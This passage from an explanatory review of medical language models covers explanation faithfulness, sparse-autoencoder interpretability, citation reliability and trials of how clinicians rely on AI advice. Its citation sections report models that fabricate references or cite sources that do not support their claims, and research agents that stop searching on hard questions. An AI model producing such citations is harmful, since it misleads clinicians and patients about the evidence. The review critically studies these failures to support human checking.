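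Tests of faithfulness can therefore differ on how much the reasoning matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which measures gave different results on the same data, and Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that the blanking test can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information available elsewhere in the case. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "90% faithful" would mean little unless the vendor named the test and ran it on the hospital's intended task.

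### Looking inside the model with sparse autoencoders

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look there for the causes of an answer instead of relying on the model's written reasons. At each stage of processing, or layer, an LLM represents the text as a long list of numbers. A concept such as "heart failure" is spread over many of these numbers, each of which also helps to represent other concepts.

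A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller neural network that tries to separate these concepts. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes how it works:

1. Software records the list of numbers, x, at one layer while the LLM processes a text.
2. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, c, in which nearly every entry is zero or close to it.
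3. It then tries to rebuild the original list from c. The rebuilt version is x̂.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term grows as the rebuilt list differs more from the original. The second is the total size of the entries in c, multiplied by a number α that the researchers choose. A higher α leaves fewer entries active but makes the rebuilt list less accurate. Each entry in c is called a feature. People name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and deciding what those texts have in common.

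In the paper's hypothetical example, a model diagnoses acute heart failure, and its active features include those for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. If a model recommended a dangerous drug, the same method might help investigators see whether the model had represented the patient's allergy at all. But an active feature may not have affected the answer, so researchers would have to repeat the counterfactual test inside the model by altering the feature and seeing whether the answer changed.

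The paper discusses the method and reports no experiment. It describes sparse autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after the fact, which can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Measured results exist for medical images. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of an image model's performance on later tasks using only 10 features. This shows that a few features can hold much of the information in a scan, but not that anyone can explain an LLM's diagnosis. Researchers have also begun to examine medical LLMs with sparse autoencoders, as in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025).

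A practising doctor is unlikely to use this soon. Each layer needs its own autoencoder, and training one typically takes 500 to 3,000 hours on a specialised processor, at $2 to $4 an hour. Physicians then have to label the features, and they may disagree. If a feature responds to chest pain, a heart damage marker and part of the electrocardiogram, one physician might label it "heart attack" and another "unstable angina". A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal numbers, so the developer would have to do this work. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient would also need a short, tested summary of the features, and nobody has shown that such a summary improves decisions.

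### Checking the medical content

Clinicians can check whether an explanation is medically correct without knowing how the model reached its answer. They need to score the explanation separately from the answer, because a correct answer can come with faulty reasoning. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, cites a medical model that reached 95% diagnostic accuracy even though 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. This second-hand figure covers one model and is probably not typical, but it shows how much the two scores can differ.

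Sim and Chen (2025) write in *Critique of impure reason* that remarkably few studies of medical LLMs examine how the models reason rather than how often they are right. One that does is *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), in which physicians checked reasoning for factual errors, hallucinations, potential harm and missing steps. They also rated its quality from 1 to 5 and chose which of two explanations gave them more confidence in the diagnosis.

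The specific checks are more useful to a hospital than the question about confidence, because a fluent but wrong explanation might score well on that question. Two clinicians could independently mark each statement in an explanation as correct, incorrect or unsupported by the patient's record, and a third could settle disagreements. They should also do this when the model's recommendation is correct, because a doctor who learns a false rule from the explanation may apply it to the next patient.

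Patients can't be expected to do this checking. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and 10 laypeople to rate the three models' replies to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT's replies the most accurate and least harmful. The laypeople gave all three models similar, favourable ratings. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

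### Whether explanations improve doctors' decisions

Earlier research found that explanations can mislead physicians into accepting wrong advice, so showing them the reasoning behind bad advice may not help them reject it. In an experiment by McDuff and colleagues, physicians who saw an LLM's list of possible diagnoses sometimes did worse than the LLM alone.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of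 five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

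Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. It also outperformed the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7 points. Taken at face value, this result strongly favours explanations.

However, the groups also received different advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One more correct case could raise a radiologist's score by as much as 5 points, which is most of the 7.2-point advantage over the single-diagnosis group.

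The researchers tried to remove this difference by keeping only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Step-by-step explanations then had no significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this analysis leaves out the cases where the AI's help mattered most. In their regression on all the cases, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the single diagnosis. The format may have helped somewhat, but better advice probably accounts for much of the gain.

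The paper proposes that step-by-step reasoning works by helping doctors tell good advice from bad. If so, they should have rejected wrong diagnoses more often when they could read the reasoning. The next table shows the share of radiologists' answers that matched GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first diagnosis if it gave a list.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
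|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists' answers matched the AI's 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis. The longer step-by-step text (about 190 words, compared with 60) apparently didn't help radiologists catch these errors, although its figure comes from only four cases. Whether the explanation was correct also made little difference overall. In the step-by-step group, radiologists agreed with correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong.

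When the advice was wrong, the list of five diagnoses had the worst results. The researchers suggest that a list can look complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. This is a plausible reason to be careful with a format that many doctors would consider good practice.

The radiologists didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so some of the matches may be coincidence, and nobody can calculate the two reliance rates (RAIR and RSR) from these data. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, which limits how much any explanation could have helped by leading them to overrule it.

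### Whether seeing a model's tools makes doctors rely on it

Some LLM systems search guidelines, examine part of an image or use a clinical calculator before they answer, and show the user these actions. A visible calculation or search gives a doctor something outside the model's own prose to inspect. (Whether displayed sources support the claims attached to them is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

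In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians assessed 315 cases with images. The study compared OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The physicians approved of the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84.1% of cases. They ranked its final answer first in 48.9% of cases, compared with 32.1% for o3 without tools and 19.0% for GPT-4o.

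In one case, a young woman with a very fast heartbeat also had poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard drug. With tools, it found a guideline warning against adenosine for patients with asthma and changed its recommendation to verapamil. The physicians' main reason for approving the model's reasoning was cited literature or guidelines in 119 of 265 cases, and visible self-correction in another 66. When they rejected the reasoning, their most common complaint was that it was circular.

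The paper describes the rankings as a measure of "behavioral trust", or reliance. But the physicians only ranked three answers and didn't act on any of them. If all three were wrong, one still had to come first, and the researchers counted that as over-reliance even if the physician would have followed none of them.

Correct answers have the opposite problem. If o3 gave the same correct answer with and without tools, only one version could rank first, and the researchers counted the other as distrusted by the physician. By this count, physicians distrusted 52.9% of the correct answers from o3 without tools but 4.6% of those from o3 with tools. Some of that gap may come from the ranking.

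Physicians may also have preferred the tool-using model mainly because its answers were better, rather than because they could see its tools. It was right in 34.9% of cases, while the published counts imply about 22% for the version without tools. Still, physicians ranked the tool-using model first in 49 of the 205 cases in which it was wrong.

### A fairer test of usefulness

A hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the model's answers the same and varying only whether doctors see the explanation. Doctors record a diagnosis before and after seeing the model's, and a randomly chosen half of the cases include its explanation. If the explanation helps doctors judge the model's advice, they should keep more of their own correct diagnoses when the model is wrong, without rejecting more of its correct advice.

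The test needs many cases of wrong advice, so staff will probably have to plant errors, each with a convincing explanation, and use past or invented cases to avoid putting patients at risk. Suppose doctors who are given wrong advice with no explanation stick to their correct answers 65% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 75% at the 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 330 such decisions with the explanation and 330 without. It will need more if a few doctors make most of the decisions, because one doctor's decisions tend to be similar. A hospital that can't manage this alone could share the cases with others that use the same tool.

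## Checking citations and their effect on doctors' decisions

A doctor who reads a model's explanation can compare it only with the patient's record and what they already know. With a citation, the doctor can open the guideline, textbook or study and see whether it supports the answer, so researchers often propose citations as the remedy for unverifiable answers. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. That security is justified only if the sources support the claims, or if doctors notice when they don't.

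### How retrieval-augmented generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents found by a search. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explains that, before the search, software usually divides the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A hospital or vendor can add a new guideline to the collection without retraining the model.

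CORA, the dermatology assistant that Chanda and colleagues built, is an "agentic" version, in which a model also decides how to search and whether to search again. Its collection contains 72 European guidelines, a standard dermatology textbook and 7,936 case reports. It answers a question in five steps:

1. **Search.** A controlling model chooses which parts of the collection to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. Software then finds the 50 passages whose embeddings are closest to the query.
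2. **Judging sufficiency.** The controlling model decides whether these passages contain enough information for an answer. If not, it states what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
3. **Ranking.** Software pools the passages from all rounds and removes duplicates. Another model ranks them by relevance and keeps the best 10.
4. **Answering.** An LLM receives the question and the 10 numbered passages, with an instruction to answer only from them.
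5. **Citing.** The LLM lists the numbers of the passages it used, and the doctor sees those passages beside the answer.

Each step can go wrong. The search may miss the relevant guideline, or the controlling model may accept passages that merely mention the right disease. The LLM also generates the list of citations, so the list can include passages that didn't influence the answer.

Retrieval can make answers more accurate, particularly for weaker models and recent material. On 2,207 multiple-choice questions, it raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, the weakest of five models tested, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but GPT-5's only from 92.7% to 93.0%. On 437 open-ended questions drawn from case reports published after the models' training ended, Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2% and GPT-5's from 77.1% to 80.5%.

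However, these results include only the questions for which the controlling model rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which were 45.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 43.8% of the open-ended ones. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor how often the search finds too little evidence and what the tool does then. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, found that some research agents stopped using their search tools on the hardest questions, where search was presumably most needed.

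### The ways a citation can fail

Suppose a model states that a drug is safe in pregnancy and cites a paper. The paper may not exist. It may be about the drug but include no pregnant women, so it doesn't establish the claim. It may contradict the claim by reporting more birth defects among women who took the drug. Or it may be a guideline that its publisher has since replaced.

A real citation can also lead to an unrelated paper. In one of Jeong's examples, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and gave an identification number from PubMed, a database of medical research. The number belonged to an eye study that had nothing to do with vaccines. The 91% figure was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial. A doctor can't confirm a claim from a bad citation, even though the claim may be true.

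A source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch when it is on topic, because the disease and the drug both match. The mismatch may be in a detail, such as a trial in adults cited for a child, or a cautious finding that the model presents as certain. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) lists what a checker should compare: whether the evidence is for or against, the people studied, the conditions, the quantities, the outcomes, the degree of certainty, and who made the finding.

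A source can also support the claim and still be wrong for the patient. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), by researchers at Google and the publisher BMJ, tested models on 4,561 clinical scenarios. The models followed guidelines more closely when they used search, but they still had trouble adapting to updated or international guidance.

OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions with references, often assumes that the user practises in the United States, according to a review titled *OpenEvidence*. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries tried it on 10 common conditions, and searches made from the United States matched management guidelines better than those made elsewhere. So a clinician in Kenya might receive a genuine, current citation for a treatment that local guidelines don't recommend.

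*When fluency outpaces provenance* reduces citation checking to three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A list of links often helps answer only the first.

### How often citations fail

Some tools now rarely fabricate references, while others often do. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, but classed 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 and 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* tested a newer model and found that only 11 of its 45 references were fully accurate and 15 could not be matched to any article in PubMed. That test used a single output, so the rate is uncertain.

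Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations in a much larger test of OpenEvidence, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

SourceCheckup, the best-known automated test of whether sources support a model's answers, splits each answer into statements and compares them with the cited sources. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven models and 800 medical questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported.

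An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about GPT-4 with web search. GPT-4's links worked 99.2% of the time, but its sources supported only 69.4% of its statements and fully supported only 54.3% of its answers. More than 20% of its answers had no sources at all, so about two-thirds of the answers with sources must have been fully supported, which is still poor for medical advice. Nearly 80% of answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, compared with only around 30% for questions from a medical forum on Reddit, where patients ask in their own words.

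These models are now old. In Jeong's 2026 test, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper, but 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. That figure was 10.6% when a different LLM judged the citations. The 16% is not directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because Jeong counted citations, while Wu and colleagues counted statements, including those without any source. Jeong's questions were also unsolved research problems, unlike most of what a doctor asks during a clinic.

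Citations can be much more reliable when a system draws on a carefully selected set of sources. *Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) describes one such system, which answered endocrinology exam questions. A clinical reviewer checked a random sample of 60 answers and found that every citation existed, was accurately represented and supported the answer. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

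There is less evidence about whether OpenEvidence's sources support its claims. According to a blog notice, *Article of Interest* (2026), Paije Wilson and four colleagues at UW–Madison asked the tool about drug treatments and found inaccuracies in its summaries of sources. The notice gives no error rate.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenEvidence did best on all five measures. Its largest lead was in source quality, where its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 38.8 percentage points.

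This result is weak evidence about citations. In the main analysis, the physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they judged source quality mostly from how the answers were written. They agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on which answer was easier to verify (weighted kappa 0.09). OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. A secondary analysis in which physicians saw the citations gave similar results, but a preference between two answers doesn't show that the sources support either one.

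### Checking a sample of answers claim by claim

A hospital can measure citation support without any access to the model. The following procedure combines methods from several studies:

1. **Collect real questions.** Staff take perhaps 50 recent questions, both simple and complex, and save each answer with its sources. Saving matters because the answer may change. When the reviewers of *OpenEvidence* repeated a question after a month, the new response included 10 new references.
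2. **Split each answer into single claims.** Wu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that a genetic condition causes disease in 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women. This contains two claims, and a source might support only one.
3. **Open each source.** The checker confirms that it exists and is the document the answer names.
4. **Find the passage and compare it with the claim.** The checker marks the claim as supported, contradicted, or not established by a source on the same topic. If the source is a patient's record, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) also requires the right patient, the right hospital visit and a consistent time. A potassium result from last year doesn't support a claim about today's.
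5. **Check whether the source is current and suitable.** The checker looks for a newer guideline and compares the people studied with the hospital's own patients.
6. **Judge separately whether the claim is true.** A correct claim with a useless citation and a false claim with a convincing one need different corrections.
7. **Find the cause of each failure.** *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) distinguishes cases where the search missed the relevant document, where the model had the document but ignored or misread it, and where the information did not exist. Better search helps only if the document was there to find.

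The hospital should report both the share of claims that are supported and the share of answers whose claims are all supported. For example, it might check 50 answers with six claims each and find 30 unsupported claims, or 10% of the total. Those 30 could be spread over 30 answers, so that 60% of answers contain a problem, or concentrated in five, so that only 10% do. In the second case, the five answers may have something in common that staff can learn to avoid. The estimate that 10% of claims are unsupported would have a margin of error of at least three or four percentage points either way.

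Checking 300 claims at three minutes each would take 15 hours, so a hospital may want an LLM to do some of the work. In the 2024 version of SourceCheckup, GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed with 105 of those verdicts. But two LLM judges produced noticeably different error rates in Jeong's test. A hospital could let an LLM make the first pass, then have clinicians check everything it rejects and a random sample of what it accepts. The sample is important because an LLM may miss the same mismatches as a hurried doctor.

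### How citations affected 46 physicians' decisions

Citation audits do not measure how doctors use the citations. Chanda and colleagues studied this in the dermatology experiment described earlier, in which 46 physicians made 736 decisions and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The physicians came from 21 countries and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. CORA's answers came with up to five passages from guidelines or the textbook, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Before giving a final answer, the physicians marked each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer, whether or not they thought that answer was correct. They were not told that some of CORA's answers were wrong. CORA used the open model Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

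The 46 physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. Another 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Overall, 37 physicians improved, eight did as well as before and one did worse.

The reliance rates reported earlier come from 110 of 171 decisions for relative AI reliance (RAIR, 64.3%) and 31 of 48 for relative self-reliance (RSR, 64.6%).

Physicians gave up 23 correct answers, 17 of them when CORA was wrong. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer. Its answer can't explain those six changes, but a passage or second thoughts might.

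The physicians' ratings of the passages partly predicted whether CORA was right. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. For 80.2% of the questions, a majority judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of those questions, compared with 65.8% of the rest. But these figures imply that CORA was wrong on 24 questions and that the majority saw support for its answer on 11 of them, so a doctor who used apparent support as a safety check would have missed nearly half of the errors.

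The next table splits the reliance rates by whether the physician making the decision had marked at least one passage as supportive. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the correct answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the correct answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
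| Physician's final answer was right | 101 of 144 (70.1%) | 40 of 75 (53.3%) |
| CORA's answer was right | 121 of 144 (84.0%) | 50 of 75 (66.7%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when the passages seemed to support a wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when no passage seemed supportive. Chanda and colleagues call this "grounding miscalibration". They argue that a citation on the right topic that doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verified.

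In the 75 cases where physicians found the passages unsupportive, they kept 23 correct answers but also turned down 33 correct recommendations. CORA was right in two-thirds of these cases, even though its passages didn't seem to support its answer. These counts cast doubt on the paper's further conclusion that the physicians' judgement served them well in such cases. Poor citations therefore did harm by making some wrong answers persuasive and some right answers easy to dismiss.

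### What the CORA study cannot show

The experiment did not randomise citation support. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. Their high ratings would then be partly a result of their change of mind and not its cause. Some questions may also have had both tempting wrong answers and passages that were easy to misread.

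Every physician saw citations, so the study doesn't show how many would have changed their answers after seeing CORA's answer alone. The study also had no group that simply reconsidered the question or looked it up in a guideline. It therefore can't separate the effect of the citations from the effects of advice, extra time and reading.

The groups that matter most for safety are also small. The 34.8% figure is based on 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%, while the interval for the corresponding 92.0% is 79.2% to 100%. The intervals are far apart, so the difference is probably not just chance, but its size is uncertain.

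The setting also differed from a clinic because the physicians had to rate every passage and could not see the names of the guidelines and the textbook. A doctor who sees a respected name might accept a passage more readily, or might notice that the guideline is for another disease. Sources can be mistaken or out of date, and so can the official answers to exam questions. Chanda and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that no source could truly have supported CORA's answer when it was wrong.

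*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 303 members of the public put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted the replies. The replies came with no citations, one or five, and for some participants the links were random ones taken from other people's questions. People trusted replies with citations more, even when the links were random, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Relevant links raised trust more than random ones.

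Participants checked the links in only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had them, and "checking" meant only hovering over a link to see its address. The experiment shows that citations can lead people to trust a reply without reading the sources. However, it measured trust, not decisions, and few participants are likely to have had a doctor's reasons to check.

### Trials of source attribution

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of citations in which thirty urologists compared UroBot with ChatGPT on ten cancer cases. The researchers built UroBot, a retrieval-based chatbot for urology that places references within its text and shows a preview of each source.

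| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiability of sources | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also preferred UroBot for accuracy, verifiability and trust. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% did not exist or were outdated, and 83% did not identify a specific section. UroBot's citations led to the right subsection and page of the guideline. This is a practical advantage because a doctor is far more likely to check a paragraph than a 200-page document.

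However, the two chatbots differed in their answers as well as their citations, so urologists may have trusted UroBot more because it was right more often. The study also had only ten cases and recorded assessments of the chatbots rather than decisions about patients. It doesn't show whether the urologists would have rejected UroBot's wrong recommendations, which made up about a quarter of the total.

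Adams, Marx and colleagues randomised 356 clinicians to test atomic fact-checking, which splits a treatment recommendation into separate claims and links each to a guideline. They collected 7,476 ratings of trust and reported a large effect on trust. Linking each claim should make checking easier, but ratings of trust don't measure whether clinicians caught more errors, and other trials have the same gap.

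In *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (2026), adding references to treatment plans raised the average rating of the plans' evidence from 2.95 to 4.21. The researchers dropped five of the 30 planned cases because their references had invalid links. The result therefore covers only references with working links, although doctors using the system would also encounter invalid ones.

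### Designs that separate proof from relevance

Chanda and colleagues propose that developers try to make a citation look only as strong as it is. They suggest testing three changes:

- The tool warns the doctor when its search found little relevant evidence.
- It marks whether each source proves the answer or only deals with the same subject.
- It requires an explicit check before the doctor changes an answer.

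A warning about weak retrieval should be fairly easy to add to a system like CORA, which already checks whether the passages it retrieves are sufficient and identifies what is missing. CORA currently uses this check only to trigger another search. If the third search also fails, it could show the doctor a note such as "no guideline found for patients with kidney failure". This would be more useful than a general warning because the doctor would know what to look up.

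Marking whether a source supports the answer is harder, since another model would probably have to do it and would make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the checking model catches 90 of them and approves 810 of the 900 supported claims. Only 10 of the 820 approved claims would then be unsupported, about 1%, compared with 10% before. Doctors would have good reason to trust the mark, which would make them less likely to notice the 10 errors. Displaying the exact sentence from the source beside the claim would at least let them see the mismatch without opening the source.

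Nobody has yet shown that these designs improve decisions. Chanda and colleagues describe an experiment that could help, in which researchers would independently vary whether the answer is correct and how good the citation is. Doctors would receive right and wrong answers, each paired with a source that supports it, one that only matches the topic, one that contradicts it, or none. A source that supports a wrong answer would have to be outdated or mistaken. If doctors abandoned correct answers more often after seeing a source that only matched the topic than after seeing no source, the difference would be due to the citation. A developer could then repeat the test with the proposed marks to see whether the difference shrinks.

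## Organising clinician review so that errors are caught

Even with confidence cut-offs, explanations and citations, some wrong answers will remain. The usual remedy is clinician review, in which a health professional checks each output and can change or reject it before it affects care. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, Bitterman, who researches AI-drafted replies to patients, considers this step essential but warns that it "isn't a single solution", because doctors who come to rely on LLMs could miss harmful errors.

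*From authoring to editing* points out that review protects patients only if reviewers are good at it and actually do it. Studies of software that drafts visit notes mostly measure time and workload, so they don't show whether either condition is met. Under the EU's oversight rules, reviewers are meant to stay alert to automation bias, but people often check automated advice badly, especially when they are busy and the advice is usually right.

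### Automation bias before LLMs

Doctors deferred to computers long before ChatGPT. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary drugs as a result in 10% of cases. In another study, faulty alerts in prescribing software increased the total number of prescribing errors.

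*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell further, from about 80% to 20%.

Sánchez treats such results as a warning, not proof, because they come from single or simulated studies. The studies also involved images, where a radiologist can adopt a suggested category with one click, so the results may not apply to an LLM's written advice.

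### A trial with planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained to use LLMs resist wrong advice from one. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically.

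Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the participants' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

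These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three with planted errors was about twice as large, between 23 and 28 points.

The trial's result is a strong reason not to count on training alone, but it has limits. Every participant had 20 hours of training, so the trial can't show whether that training helped. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so it also can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it. And the tool gave seriously wrong advice in half of all cases, which makes it much worse than anything a hospital would knowingly buy.

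### Trials in which clinicians had an LLM's help

In an earlier trial, the problem was that physicians gained little from the good advice available to them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with conventional resources only, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access to it either didn't ask for its advice effectively or didn't accept it.

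Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same six cases to test a more structured way of working. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 US physicians who took part, one group saw the model's analysis before answering and the other answered first.

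Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who answered first, using only conventional resources, averaged 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards. The gain was therefore 7 to 10 percentage points, although some of the second group's improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case. The AI alone scored about 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score.

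The model also made some answers worse. Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8% of the total. Eleven of those 12 scores fell by one point out of four.

A doctor talking with a patient has less time to consider advice than one reading a written case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

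The software also generated suggestions in the unassisted consultations but hid them from the doctors, which shows how often doctors make the same mistake as the model by coincidence. When the model was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. The 17-point difference may be due to automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. Counting every match as overreliance would exaggerate the problem considerably.

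The cases were deliberately hard, and the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. The paper also lists the assistant's manufacturer, Medsys AI, as an affiliation.

The largest trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers treating real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For 52 of the officers, GPT-4o read each patient's record as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with comments. The analysis covered 9,347 patients.

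Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It was also too small to detect rare harms.

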